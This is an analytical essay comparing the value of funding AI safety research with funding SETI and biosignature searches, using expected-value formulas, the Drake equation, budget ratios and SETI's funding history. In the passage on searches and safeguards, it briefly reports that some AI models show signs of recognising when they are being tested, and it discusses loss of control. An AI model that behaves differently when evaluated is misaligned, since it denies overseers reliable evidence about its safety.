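# Comparing the Odds of AI Catastrophe with Other Long-Shot Research Bets

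## What has to be compared between two long-shot research bets

A long-shot research bet is a research programme with a small or unknown chance of success and a very large payoff if it succeeds. AI safety research may be one such bet, and the search for life beyond Earth may be another. A foundation that can fund only one has to compare programmes that differ in subject, urgency and the kind of good they would do.

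AI safety research aims to make AI systems trustworthy and keep them under human control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) divides the technical work into four areas: assessing risks, building systems that do what their designers specified, monitoring systems after release, and preparing society for the failures that still occur. Much of the case for funding this work rests on the possibility of an AI catastrophe, which is an existential catastrophe caused by AI. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. One proposed route to an AI catastrophe is loss of control, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, when regaining control is impossible or extremely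 costly.

The search for alien life is part of astrobiology, the study of the origin, extent and detection of life in the universe. A draft strategy from NASA (2026) covers topics from the chemistry that preceded life to the design of missions that might find it. Some astrobiologists look for biosignatures, observable signs of life such as a gas that organisms produce. The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) looks for technosignatures, observable signs of technology such as a narrow-band radio signal. *A Technosignature Survey Of The Anti-Solar Point* (Gerrard and Sheikh, 2026) uses an array of radio dishes in California to search the spot in the sky directly opposite the Sun. Astronomers on a planet in that direction could watch Earth cross the face of the Sun and might choose that moment to send a signal.

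### Five quantities

People who compare such programmes often ask only how likely the scenario is. A funder needs four more numbers:

- *P* is the probability that the scenario is real. For SETI, the scenario might be that a detectable transmitter exists. For AI safety, it might be that AI will cause a catastrophe unless someone finds a way to prevent it.
- *s* is the chance that the research succeeds if the scenario is real and the funder pays.
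- *s*₀ is the chance of the same success if the funder does not pay, because other people would do the work anyway.
- *V* is the payoff from success.
- *C* is the cost.

Together they give the value of a dollar:

$$\text{value per dollar} = \frac{P \times (s - s_0) \times V}{C}$$

The top of the fraction is an expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The sum has a single term because the formula gives failure a value of zero, which is a simplification. *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* (Margot, 2026), for example, describes a SETI programme with a course attached. About 200 undergraduates have taken the course, and a funder may want to count their training whether or not anyone ever finds a signal.

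The probability of a scenario, *P*, and the chance of success if it holds, *s*, only make sense as a pair. Suppose a SETI funder defines the scenario as "intelligent life exists somewhere in the galaxy". *P* may then be high, but *s* is low, since many civilisations might send nothing that a telescope on Earth could pick up. If the scenario is instead "someone is aiming a powerful beacon at Earth", *P* falls and *s* rises. Their product stays the same because only the description of the scenario has changed. Margot thinks SETI is most likely to succeed if beacons exist and are easy to recognise, and adds that nobody can assume or rule out their existence. Comparing the probability of alien life with the probability of AI catastrophe is therefore close to useless until the person making the comparison has defined both scenarios and estimated the chance of success in each.

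An example with invented numbers shows how much the scenario probability can mislead. Two bets have the same cost and payoff, and nobody else would do the work, so *s*₀ is zero.

| | Bet A | Bet B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the scenario is real | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Chance of success if it is real | 0.0001 | 0.05 |
| Probability of a payoff | 0.00005 | 0.0005 |

Bet A pays off once in 20,000 tries and Bet B once in 2,000, so Bet B is worth ten times as much. Bet B's scenario is fifty times less likely than Bet A's, but its chance of success in that scenario is five hundred times higher.

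Now suppose that other funders would have given Bet B a success chance of 0.045 anyway. This funder's money adds only 0.005, the probability of a payoff that the money buys drops to 0.00005, and the two bets are level. A tenfold error in any one of these numbers would have done the same. That matters because for real long-shot bets a tenfold error is easy to make. (When *P* is tiny and *V* is enormous, the multiplication raises a further problem, Pascal's mugging, in which a minute probability dictates a choice that seems absurd.)

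### The next dollar

Marginal value, the good done by the next unit of money or work, is what counts when comparing research bets, because funders are almost always deciding whether to add money to what is already there. A field's total value is what the world would lose if the whole field vanished. Preventing human extinction would be worth an enormous amount, but that doesn't mean the next dollar of AI safety research is worth much.

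In an essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former Oxford research group, Owen Cotton-Barratt uses a simple model to show how marginal value falls as a field grows. The chance that one extra dollar produces a solution is *k*/*z*, where *z* is total spending on the problem so far and *k* is a constant that measures tractability, or how much of the problem a given amount of work can be expected to solve. Each doubling of total spending is therefore equally likely to produce the solution. Cotton-Barratt suggests a *k* of about 1/15 for a problem with even odds of being solved by the time total spending has grown a thousandfold. With that value, another million dollars raises the chance of success by about 0.7 percentage points in a field that has spent 10 million dollars, but by about 0.007 points in a field that has spent a billion, even if the payoff is identical in both.

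The model also accounts for what would happen without the money more carefully than a single number like *s*₀ can. If one funder holds back, the work usually still happens, but later. In a year when a field spends *R* dollars, one more dollar brings the solution forward by 1/*R* of a year, and the gain is that fraction of a year's benefit. Cotton-Barratt applies this to nuclear fusion with rough inputs: annual spending *R* of 5 billion dollars, an annual benefit *B* of 1,000 billion, and a probability *p* of 0.5 that success comes before total spending reaches 100 times its present level.

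$$\frac{B \times p}{R \times \ln(100)} = \frac{1000 \times 0.5}{5 \times 4.6} \approx 22$$

Each dollar would return about 22 dollars of benefit to society. The guess about difficulty, the factor of 100, enters only through a logarithm, so even a bad guess rarely changes the answer by more than a factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt makes exceptions for problems that may be impossible and problems that nobody could solve soon at any price. Long-shot bets tend to be problems of these kinds. If no one is transmitting, no amount of money will find a signal, and the logarithm does nothing to narrow down *p*.

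### Searches and safeguards

Unlike AI safety research, fusion research and SETI would still provide the benefit of an answer if it came late.

SETI is a search, and it succeeds if its hypothesis is true and the instruments are good enough to show it. AI safety research is a safeguard, so it helps only if the danger is real and the work changes the outcome. Even if the danger is real, the extra research has no value if no research could avert the catastrophe, or if AI developers would have averted it without help.

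A safeguard can even do harm. *When is AI safety research harmful?* argues that developers will accept more risk than is good for society, but only up to some threshold. Safety research might bring a system's risk to just below that threshold. The developers then release a system they would otherwise have held back, though releasing it may still be a terrible gamble for everyone else. In the formula, *s* is then smaller than *s*₀ and the value of the money is negative. The argument assumes that the developer would have held back without the research, and it is much weaker if a competitor would have released something equally dangerous anyway.

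The two kinds of programme also differ in how anyone would recognise success. SETI researchers have fairly strict criteria. A signal must be narrower in frequency than any natural source can produce, drift in frequency as one from a transmitter on a moving planet would, and come from one point in the sky. In the survey by Gerrard and Sheikh, software flagged nearly 170 million signals. Filtering and inspection by eye have so far left 25 of interest, from 10 positions, and the team plans to observe all 10 again. If one of those signals reappeared at the same position, other observatories could check it.

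A safeguard that works leaves no comparable trace. If no AI catastrophe happens, the research may have prevented it, or there may never have been any danger. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, much of it from testing AI systems before release, and that evidence has become less reliable. Casper and Mindermann report that some models now show signs of recognising when they are being tested, which makes the results harder to trust. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed until a model is in use.

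A search that finds nothing still sets an upper limit on how common its target is. *Simulating the Stellar Bycatch* (2025), a study of radio surveys, explains the reasoning. If a survey should produce λ detections on average, the chance that it produces none is *e*^(−λ), which drops to 5% when λ is about 3. So if astronomers check *n* stars and find no transmitter, they can say with 95% confidence that the share of stars with a detectable transmitter is below roughly 3/*n*. Margot divides this limit by the share of detectable signals that the software catches (94% for the UCLA search) and by the share of the time that a transmitter points at Earth. The UCLA search has covered more than 70,000 stars, and all of its roughly 100 million candidate signals turned out to be human-made. The resulting limit is that fewer than about 1 in 16,000 stars within 20,000 light years host a transmitter that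 the search could detect.

The limit covers only transmitters that are about 2,300 times as powerful as the planetary radar at Arecibo and that point at Earth all the time. For transmitters that point here 1% of the time, the same formula gives a limit a hundred times looser, about 1 star in 160. Astronomers can still state exactly what they have and have not excluded.

Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that the AI systems of the time lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control. The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is therefore weak evidence about more capable systems.

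The comparison also has to consider whether the work can wait. Cotton-Barratt compares spending a dollar on research now with investing it for a year and spending it then. Waiting earns interest, while spending now gives a small chance of having the answer a year sooner. Delaying SETI for a year loses at most a year of knowing about aliens, but delaying a safeguard can lose the entire payoff if the danger arrives during that year.

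This is an advantage for AI safety research, but not a decisive one. Bengio and colleagues think that managing a potential loss of control could require substantial advance preparation. They also describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A safeguard has to be ready before the danger arrives, but nobody knows when that will be, and work done long before then may be aimed at the wrong kind of system.

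### Frequencies and credences

A frequency is the share of cases in which something happens, and people measure it by counting. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Both are numbers between 0 and 1, so they are easy to confuse.

The search for biosignatures involves both. The fraction of rocky, temperate planets with life is a frequency, which nobody has measured yet. An astronomer's belief about that fraction is a credence. In *What if we find nothing?*, Angerhausen, Balbi and colleagues (2025) worked out how five different prior beliefs, ranging from optimistic to extremely pessimistic, should change if telescopes keep finding lifeless planets. After about 40 perfectly reliable observations with no sign of life, an astronomer could be 99.9% confident that no more than 20% of such planets have life. After about 80, the limit falls to 10%. They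 also found that with 20 to 50 perfect observations, the conclusions depend relatively little on the starting belief. An earlier paper, Balbi and Grimaldi's *Quantifying the information impact of future searches for exoplanetary biosignatures* (2020), applied similar reasoning to positive detections as well.

That holds for the upper limit, but the best guess still depends heavily on the prior. Suppose two people observe 40 empty planets and apply the same updating rule. The one who began by treating every fraction as equally likely now expects about 2.4% of planets to have life, while the one who began with the extremely pessimistic prior expects about 0.01%. Their estimates differ by a factor of nearly 200 because the observations rule out only the high fractions, and below those the estimate still depends mostly on the prior.

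For AI catastrophe there is no count, so every figure for *P* is a credence. Many researchers' credences are too high for the danger to qualify as a long shot. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers reports a median of 5% for human extinction or something similar. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts for a less extreme event, in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity. The median expert on its panel, polled in May and June 2026, gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

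The research may still be a long shot. A 10% chance of disaster gives a value for *P* but not for *s* − *s*₀, about which the experts can say much less. Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear whether current approaches to misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that conflicts with people's intentions, will be enough as systems become more capable.

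## Dividing money between the search for alien microbes and the search for alien signals

Biosignature research and SETI are easier to compare with each other than with AI safety, because both can succeed only if life has started somewhere other than Earth. Lingam and Loeb (2018) relied on this shared condition in *Relative Likelihood of Success in the Searches for Primitive versus Intelligent Extraterrestrial Life*. Using a model simple enough to check by hand, they estimated how many worlds each search would find and used the ratio to calculate a yearly sum for SETI.

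### The Drake equation

The model is a variant of the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake wrote to give structure to a 1961 meeting on SETI at Green Bank, West Virginia:

$$N = R_* \, f_p \, n_e \, f_l \, f_i \, f_c \, L$$

*N* is the number of civilisations in the Milky Way that people on Earth could detect at a given time. The factors are:

- *R*\* is the number of stars that form in the galaxy each year.
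- *f*ₚ is the fraction of stars with planets.
- *n*ₑ is the number of habitable planets in each such system.
- *f*ₗ is the fraction of habitable planets on which life arises.
- *f*ᵢ is the fraction of living planets that produce intelligence.
- *f*꜀ is the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable.
- *L* is the average number of years for which they stay detectable.

The first six factors of the Drake equation multiply to give the rate at which detectable civilisations appear, and multiplying that rate by their average lifetime gives the number that exist at any moment. If the galaxy produces one detectable civilisation a century and each lasts 10,000 years, about 100 exist at any moment. Astronomers have good estimates of the star formation rate and the fraction of stars with planets, but nobody has a good estimate of *f*ₗ, the fraction of habitable planets where life arises,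 or *f*ᵢ, the fraction of those where intelligence evolves.

### Building the ratio

For biosignatures, Lingam and Loeb imagine the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) looking for gases in the atmospheres of planets that pass in front of small, dim stars called M-dwarfs. About 30,000 stars are close enough, within roughly 100 light years. Each has *f*ₑ habitable planets, and life arises on a fraction *f*ₗ of them. About a fifth of the stars are free of the frequent flares that can alter a planet's gases. One planet in a thousand crosses its star as seen from Earth and suits the telescope. Lingam and Loeb assume a chance of 0.1 that the telescope then recognises life that is there. The expected number of finds is

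$$N_b = 30{,}000 \times f_e f_l \times 0.2 \times 0.001 \times 0.1 = 0.6\, f_e f_l$$

The SETI estimate covers deliberate radio or laser signals, which a species with roughly human technology could send across most of the galaxy, so 100 billion stars are within reach. It uses the same *f*ₑ and *f*ₗ. It assumes that technological species arise on a tenth of worlds with life and last 10,000 of the galaxy's 10 billion years, so a millionth of them are active now, and that all active species broadcast. If neither side knows where to aim, the chance that a telescope on Earth catches the beam is also one in a million.

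$$N_t = 10^{11} \times f_e f_l \times 0.1 \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 0.01\, f_e f_l$$

Dividing the second number by the first gives the ratio, δ:

$$\delta = \frac{N_t}{N_b} = \frac{0.01\, f_e f_l}{0.6\, f_e f_l} \approx 0.02$$

The ratio no longer contains *f*ₑ or *f*ₗ. Lingam and Loeb call this one of the model's greatest advantages, because the origin of life is among the hardest problems in science and estimating the ratio no longer requires solving it.

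The two *f*ₗ's cancel only if life is as common around M-dwarfs as elsewhere, because the biosignature search covers only nearby M-dwarfs while the signal search covers every kind of star. Lingam and Loeb accept that M-dwarfs may be hostile to life. If they are, the chance of finding biosignatures falls by more than SETI's chance of success, and the ratio rises.

Both searches are also poor bets, which the ratio doesn't show. If every star had a habitable planet and every habitable planet had life, the expected number of finds would be 0.6 for the biosignature search and 0.01 for the signal search. If life arises on only one habitable planet in 100,000, both numbers are 100,000 times smaller, but the ratio is still 0.02. Lingam and Loeb acknowledge that they sidestep the question of whether either search is worth doing in absolute terms.

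SETI gets as much as 2% only because of the size of the galaxy. When Lingam and Loeb apply the model to artefacts such as city lights or industrial pollution, which telescopes could find only on the same nearby planets as biosignatures, the ratio drops to about 0.00001. If sender and receiver could each work out where to point, however, the chance of catching a beam might rise from a millionth to nearly one, which would make signals thousands of times easier to find than microbes.

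### Turning the ratio into a budget

JWST cost about 10 billion dollars and was planned in 2018 to operate for at most ten years. After allowing for the telescope's other uses, Lingam and Loeb estimate spending on biosignatures at half a billion dollars a year. They then propose funding each search in proportion to the number of worlds it is expected to find. SETI would get 2% of the biosignature figure, or 10 million dollars a year. Breakthrough Listen, a private SETI programme, had pledged 100 million dollars over a decade, which is the same annual amount.

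Their general formula has one more factor, because a long-lived species may settle new sites and broadcast from each of them. They assume one new site every 10,000 years:

$$\text{SETI budget per year} \approx 10 \text{ million dollars} \times \frac{f_i}{0.1} \times \frac{L}{10^4} \times \left(1 + \frac{L}{10^4}\right)$$

With a lifetime of 10,000 years the bracket equals 2, so the strict answer is 20 million dollars. Lingam and Loeb quote 10 million, which is fair enough for an estimate this rough. The other inputs matter far more. Every value in this table comes from their own discussion:

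| Fraction of living worlds with intelligence | Average lifetime | Ratio δ | SETI budget per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 years | 0.04 | $20 million |
| 0.1 | 1,000 years | 0.002 | $1.1 million |
| 0.00000001 | 10,000 years | 0.000000004 | $2 |
| 0.1 | 1 million years | 200 | $101 billion |

The two-dollar budget follows from a respectable view of evolution. In some models, four improbable steps separate the first life on Earth from a technological species. If each has a 1 in 100 chance, the chance of all four is 10⁻⁸. Lingam and Loeb also describe the opposite view, that evolution can reach complex life by many routes. Its supporters point to tool-making and culture in other animals, and some of them put the fraction close to 1.

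The 101 billion dollar figure requires only that a few technological species survive for a long time. If 1% of them last 100 million years and the rest die out within 10,000, the average lifetime is about a million years. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) adds that long-lasting technosignatures are visible over a larger volume of space, so a search is more likely to find them than their numbers alone would suggest. The spread of lifetimes, which nobody knows, therefore matters more than any typical lifetime.

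The model does not settle the budget, because it can support anything from two dollars to 101 billion dollars. The figure of 10 million depends on the assumptions chosen for *f*ᵢ and *L*.

### A payoff that cancels the odds

Counting worlds gives a planet of microbes the same value as a civilisation. Lingam and Loeb correct for this by multiplying SETI's budget by κ, the impact of finding intelligence relative to finding microbes. They think κ should be at least about 10. Contact might bring new science and technology. It would also improve the prospects for finding microbes, since any technological species presumably had a great many simpler ancestors. They add that the impact would be considerable even if the outcome were bad. But a funder cares whether an impact is good or bad as well as how large it is, and a real chance of harm would be a reason to spend less on SETI.

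A κ of 10 raises the rounded budget from 10 million dollars a year to 100 million. It does little for the pessimist, whose two dollars become twenty. Lingam and Loeb then make what they call a more unorthodox proposal: let κ equal 1/*f*ᵢ, so that the find becomes more valuable exactly as fast as it becomes less likely. The intelligence fraction drops out:

$$\text{SETI budget per year} \approx 100 \text{ million dollars} \times \frac{L}{10^4} \times \left(1 + \frac{L}{10^4}\right)$$

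A lifetime of 10,000 years now justifies spending 100 million dollars a year, or 200 million with the bracket included, whether intelligence is common or almost nonexistent. The paper's main recommendation depends on this step. It calls for at least 10 million dollars a year in federal money if species last a thousand years on average. With κ left out and *f*ᵢ at 0.1, a thousand-year lifetime justifies 1.1 million dollars a year.

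The result looks robust because it no longer depends on *f*ᵢ, the least certain number in the model, but that number is as uncertain as before. At an *f*ᵢ of 10⁻⁸, the rule values one civilisation as much as 100 million living planets. Even if every star had life around it, the expected number of broadcasting sites in the galaxy would then be about 0.002, yet SETI would still receive $200 million a year. Proof that intelligence is a million times rarer than that would not change the budget.

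Lingam and Loeb compare their proposal to a demand curve on which price is inversely proportional to quantity. Economists use such curves, but other shapes are possible. If the value of a find rose with the square root of its rarity, κ would be 10,000 at an *f*ᵢ of 10⁻⁸ and the budget would be $20,000. The budget depends heavily on the exponent, and the paper gives no evidence for the one it uses.

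Assuming that a discovery is worth more because it is less likely would justify any long-shot research bet. A discovery can be very valuable, and its rarity may be part of the reason, but funders have to estimate that value separately from the probability. They could, for instance, ask people what each discovery would be worth to them before telling them the odds.

### Proportional shares and the next dollar

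Suppose everyone agrees on the odds and the payoffs. Should the money follow them in proportion?

Proportional funding is right under one particular assumption about diminishing returns. Give biosignatures a weight of 1 and SETI a weight of 0.02, where a weight is the expected value of a search at equal funding. The best split of a fixed budget is the one at which the next dollar does equal good in both searches, because otherwise moving a dollar would improve matters. If the marginal value of each search is its weight divided by the money *x* it already has, the condition is

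$$\frac{1}{x_b} = \frac{0.02}{x_t}$$

and SETI should get 2% of what biosignatures get. Other assumptions about returns give very different splits of the same 510 million dollars:

| How marginal value falls as spending *x* grows | SETI's share |
|---|---|
| It stays constant | nothing |
| As 1/√*x* | $0.2 million |
| As 1/*x* | $10 million |
| As 1/*x*² | $63 million |

Cotton-Barratt gives a reason to expect the third row. Marginal value falls as 1/*x* in the model for a single problem, and it tends to do the same across a field of many separate problems whose difficulties range over several orders of magnitude. Cotton-Barratt warns that the pattern can fail near the start of a field, and excludes cases where one discovery is much larger than the next. SETI is a poor fit on both counts, because it is a small field and its first confirmed signal would be far more important than anything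 else it has found.

A young survey may be closer to the first row. When astronomers have checked only a tiny part of the sky, checking twice as many stars roughly doubles the chance of a find, so each extra dollar is worth about as much as the one before. In that range, a funder should back whichever search offers more value per dollar until the good targets run out.

The weights must also be expected values. Suppose we are ten times as likely to find a biosignature as a signal, but a signal would be worth ten times as much. Dividing the money by the odds alone gives the biosignature search 91%. But the two searches have equal expected value, so the best split is half each if the marginal value of funding a search falls as 1/*x*, where *x* is the amount spent on it. Lingam and Loeb's κ is the right kind of correction, provided that someone estimates it independently.

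A more serious gap is that δ compares the number of finds from the two surveys but leaves out the cost of running SETI. If the paper's kind of blind search costs 1 million dollars a year, SETI offers ten times as many finds per dollar as the biosignature programme, but only a tenth as many if it costs 100 million. SETI's budget is instead scaled to the cost of JWST, so an overrun on the telescope would, oddly, entitle SETI to more money.

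*Valuing life detection missions* (2018) rates missions separately on cost, certainty, payoff and other qualities. It gives the same top rating for payoff to drilling deep into Mars and to sampling a plume from an ocean moon such as Enceladus, but the drilling gets four dollar signs for cost and the plume mission gets two. These ratings are cruder than a ratio of expected finds, but more useful to a funder.

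Expanding SETI may cost unusually little. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, point out that researchers can search for signals in data that radio telescopes already collect for other purposes, and add technosignature goals to planned missions. The case for funding this work rests on its low cost and does not require a value for *f*ᵢ.

### Replacing single guesses with distributions

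Lingam and Loeb concede that their use of single values is a weakness and that treating the factors statistically would be more realistic. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) had done this for the Drake equation. The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the expectation that the galaxy is full of civilisations and the absence of any sign of them.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a toy example in which nine factors are multiplied to get the chance that intelligence arises at a star. Each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint, 0.1, for every factor gives a chance of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and the chance of it having none would be about 4 in 10⁴⁴. If all nine factors are instead drawn at random many times, the galaxy is empty 21% of the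 time.

Both calculations give an average of 100 civilisations, but the probability of none differs. A few low draws among the nine factors are enough to leave the galaxy with no civilisations, while a few high draws produce very many and bring the average back up. A rule that divides money by the expected number of worlds, as Lingam and Loeb's does, would divide it the same way in both cases.

Sandberg and colleagues gave each factor in the Drake equation a range that reflects current knowledge. For the rate at which life starts on a habitable planet, they used a distribution with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The mean number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy was 27 million, but the median was 0.32. They put the chance that humanity is alone at about 52% for the galaxy and about 38% for the observable universe.

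These percentages depend on judgement calls, especially about the origin of life. As a check, Sandberg and colleagues also drew each factor at random from other researchers' published estimates. This gave a 30% chance of an empty galaxy, even though most published estimates of *N* are above 100. Confident single guesses still make an empty galaxy look far less likely than the disagreement among the guessers implies.

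The same treatment changes the SETI budget. Suppose a funder thinks *f*ᵢ could be anything from 10⁻⁸ to 1, with each power of ten equally likely. Lingam and Loeb's original formula gives a budget of $20,000 a year at the median of 0.0001 and $11 million a year at the mean of about 0.054. The expected number of finds depends on the mean, so even a funder who takes the two-dollar scenario seriously ends up near the original recommendation without adjusting the payoff.

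This is a better argument for the 10 million dollars than setting κ to 1/*f*ᵢ, because evidence can overturn it. About 90% of the mean comes from values of *f*ᵢ above 0.1, though there is only a one-in-eight chance that *f*ᵢ is that high. The funder is in effect betting that intelligence is common. If biologists ruled that out, the budget would rightly fall sharply.

### The case for rebalancing

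In *From Extraterrestrial Microbes to Alien Intelligence* (2025), Loeb and two psychologists, Eldadi and Tenenbaum, argue that the United States spends far too little on the search for alien signals relative to the search for microbes. They cite more than 10 billion dollars over two decades for the Habitable Worlds Observatory, a planned NASA space telescope, and about 65 million dollars a year for NASA's astrobiology programme. By comparison, they say, SETI has received almost no federal money since Congress ended NASA's SETI programme in 1993.

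They don't say exactly how the money should be split. They want SETI in the core of the next ten-year plan for American astronomy, members of the public on funding panels, and a minimum share of research money for high-risk projects of public interest. They also want a programme to study objects from other star systems that pass through the solar system, as 3I/ATLAS did in 2025. A new observatory in Chile may find between one and ten such objects a year.

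Lingam and Loeb's rule gives this case some support. Ten billion dollars over 20 years is $500 million a year, the same base they used, so SETI would get about $10 million a year. On a base of $65 million, it would get $1.3 million. Both amounts are well above zero but far from equal funding. Eldadi and colleagues cite Lingam and Loeb's paper as evidence that the two searches have comparable scientific merit, although Lingam and Loeb recommend "significantly more funding" for the search for primitive life.

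Much of their case rests on surveys. In one, 58.2% of astrobiologists agreed that intelligent aliens probably exist, and 86.6% agreed that basic alien life probably does. These percentages measure opinion among astrobiologists, and even a high chance that aliens exist somewhere wouldn't tell us how likely SETI is to find them.

The stronger support comes from Wright, Haqq-Misra and colleagues (2022), in *The Case for Technosignatures*, a paper that Lingam co-wrote. They start from a Drake-style ratio:

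$$\frac{N(\text{tech})}{N(\text{bio})} = f_t \, \frac{L_t}{L_b}$$

Here *f*ₜ is the fraction of planets with life that develop detectable technology, and *L*ₜ and *L*_b are how long technology and life stay detectable. The ratio seems bound to be small because technology needs life first and has been around for much less time, but Wright and colleagues argue that this holds only if technology stays on the planet where it began and does not outlast its makers. In the solar system, only Earth has an obvious biosphere, but Earth, Mars, Venus and Jupiter all have potentially detectable technology on or around them. If machines spread between stars, sites of technology could outnumber planets with life by as much as 10 billion to one.

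This removes a hidden assumption but doesn't supply a number to replace it. Wright and colleagues call such a galaxy plausible and conclude that neither search is clearly superior. Eldadi and colleagues go further and credit them with showing that technosignatures may have detection advantages "spanning 20 orders of magnitude". That range describes how much power a civilisation might command, from humanity's present supply to the output of a galaxy. Wright and colleagues judge that life and technology on present-day Earth are about equally detectable.

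Counting the Habitable Worlds Observatory's entire cost of 10 billion dollars toward the search for microbes overstates the imbalance between the two budgets several times over. Eldadi and colleagues treat the observatory as a biosignature mission that cannot detect intelligence, but *Early Exploration of the Scientific Discovery Space for the Habitable Worlds Observatory* (Dressing, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes 70 possible investigations for it, of which 10 concern living worlds. The rest deal with galaxies, the chemical elements and planetary systems.

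The telescope might also detect signs of technology. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2025) examined which of ten scenarios for Earth's future an observer with such a telescope could detect from another star. The most common detectable sign was carbon dioxide together with nitrogen dioxide from large-scale combustion, and two scenarios had enough city lighting to be detected. But the scenarios have no probabilities attached, and the gases alone might not convince anyone that they came from technology. *Earth Detecting Earth* (2025) estimates that a six-metre space telescope outside the solar system could not see city lights at Earth's present level of urbanisation.

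A direct reply, the blog post *Harvard Astronomer Latest!* (2025), sums up the proposal as "Shut everything down and give me the money!" That is unfair, since Eldadi and colleagues ask for additions and a minimum share. Two comments below the post have more substance. One reader disputes the claim that no funded mission could intercept an interstellar object, because a European comet mission due to launch in 2029 could intercept one if a suitable target appeared. Another writes that NASA, facing large proposed cuts, is in no position to redirect money to SETI.

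Vidal and colleagues would give both searches equal resources, which they believe would dramatically improve the overall chance of finding life. They also say it is very hard to guess which search will succeed first. That uncertainty can support an equal split, but only for someone who also thinks the payoffs are similar and returns diminish at about the same rate. Researchers currently give biosignatures far more attention than technosignatures. DeMarines (2026), in *Signs and Signatures of Intelligence*, counted 23 sessions on biosignatures and one on technosignatures at the main astrobiology conference of 2026. The ratio of technosignature to biosignature sessions was therefore about 0.04, higher than Lingam and Loeb's 0.02.

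### Why the method stops at astrobiology

The ratio between SETI and biosignatures is computable, however roughly, because *f*ₗ appears on both sides. In a comparison between SETI and AI safety it appears on only one. With Lingam and Loeb's values for SETI and the terms of the general formula for AI safety, the ratio for two programmes of equal cost is

$$\frac{0.01\, f_e f_l \times V_{\text{signal}}}{P \times (s - s_0) \times V_{\text{safety}}}$$

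The bottom line is the chance that the money averts an AI catastrophe, multiplied by the payoff.

Nothing on the top line appears on the bottom. The closest link is *L*, since a short average lifetime for technological species might mean that they tend to destroy themselves, perhaps with AI. That would lower SETI's prospects and raise the estimate of the danger, so the two effects would compound instead of cancelling. The evidence for this link is also weak so far. Sandberg and colleagues find that the lack of any sign of alien civilizations mainly suggests that life is rare, and is very little evidence about whether humanity will soon go extinct.

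The payoffs have no common unit either. Lingam and Loeb needed κ to weigh one kind of discovery against another, and here a funder would have to weigh a discovery against an averted disaster. The comparison with AI safety also depends on *f*ₗ, with its full uncertainty. The top line starts from 0.01 expected signals per habitable planet per star if life arises on every habitable planet, but from 10⁻²² if it arises on one in 10²⁰. That difference shifts the comparison with AI safety by 20 orders of magnitude but doesn't change the split between SETI and biosignatures.

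## Why SETI lost public funding while other speculative searches kept it

The modern case for SETI began with *Searching for Interstellar Communications* (1959), in which the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison proposed listening near 1,420 megahertz. Hydrogen emits radio waves at this frequency, and radio astronomers on any planet would know it. Cocconi and Morrison thought the probability of success was difficult to estimate, "but if we never search, the chance of success is zero".

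The same is true of any search, so the remark can't show that this one is worth its cost. It puts *s*₀, the chance of success without the money, at about zero and gives no values for the other quantities. Congress and private donors later judged those quantities very differently.

### From NASA to private donors

NASA took up SETI in the 1970s and spent about $110 million on it over 20 years, according to Steven Dick, the agency's former chief historian, in Scientific American's *Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence Nets Historic Cash Infusion*. In February 1978, Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin gave NASA's SETI plan his monthly "Golden Fleece" award for wasteful public spending. In a statement reprinted in CAFE's *We Have Looked in the Haystack Very Little*, he accused NASA of exploiting the popularity of *Star Wars* and *Close Encounters of the Third Kind*. Proxmire persuaded Congress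 to cut the programme's funding for a year in 1981. The astronomer Carl Sagan then talked him into dropping his campaign, and funding resumed.

SETI's public funding lasted until NASA started observing in earnest. Shortly before a planned ten-year search began in October 1992, Representative John Duncan got SETI struck from a House bill. Veggeberg reported in *NASA Search for Extraterrestrials Faces Uncertain Funding Future* that congressional staff blamed the "giggle factor", meaning that members could easily get their names in print by linking the programme with little green men. The following year, according to KQED, Senator Richard Bryan told the head of NASA that something in the agency's budget "doesn't pass the smell test". The Independent reported that Bryan also called the programme a "great Martian chase", although it had nothing to do with Mars. Congress cancelled the programme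 within a year of its start. At the time it cost about $12 million a year, less than a thousandth of NASA's budget.

Private donors took over, and Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, gave more than $30 million towards the Allen Telescope Array in California. The money ran out with 42 of a planned 350 dishes built, and the array shut down for a time in 2011. Haqq-Misra (2017), in *Funding the search for extraterrestrial intelligence with a lottery bond*, attributes much of the difficulty to the unknown odds. Grants last a few years at most, and nobody can say how long SETI will take. Haqq-Misra proposes a bond that pays interest indefinitely, with a prize draw if someone finds aliens. To give SETI $10 million a year, though, the bond's fund would have to grow by 13.5% a year for its first ten years, which few investors could promise.

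Two much larger gifts followed. The investor Yuri Milner launched Breakthrough Listen in 2015 with $100 million over ten years. Physics Today's *SETI gets a $100 million boost from philanthropy* reports that $2 million a year of this went to the Green Bank Telescope in West Virginia, which was then at risk of losing all its National Science Foundation funding. Franklin Antonio, an early employee of the chip maker Qualcomm, died in 2022 and left $200 million to the SETI Institute, a research organisation in California. The institute decided to keep the money as an endowment, according to *Spending the SETI Institute's $200 Million Gift* (Cooper, Patane and Chokali, 2023).

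| Source of money | Sum | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| NASA, 1970s to 1993 | $110 million | $5.5 million |
| Breakthrough Listen, 2015 to 2025 | $100 million | $10 million |
| Antonio's bequest | $200 million | $8 million, if the institute spends 4% a year |

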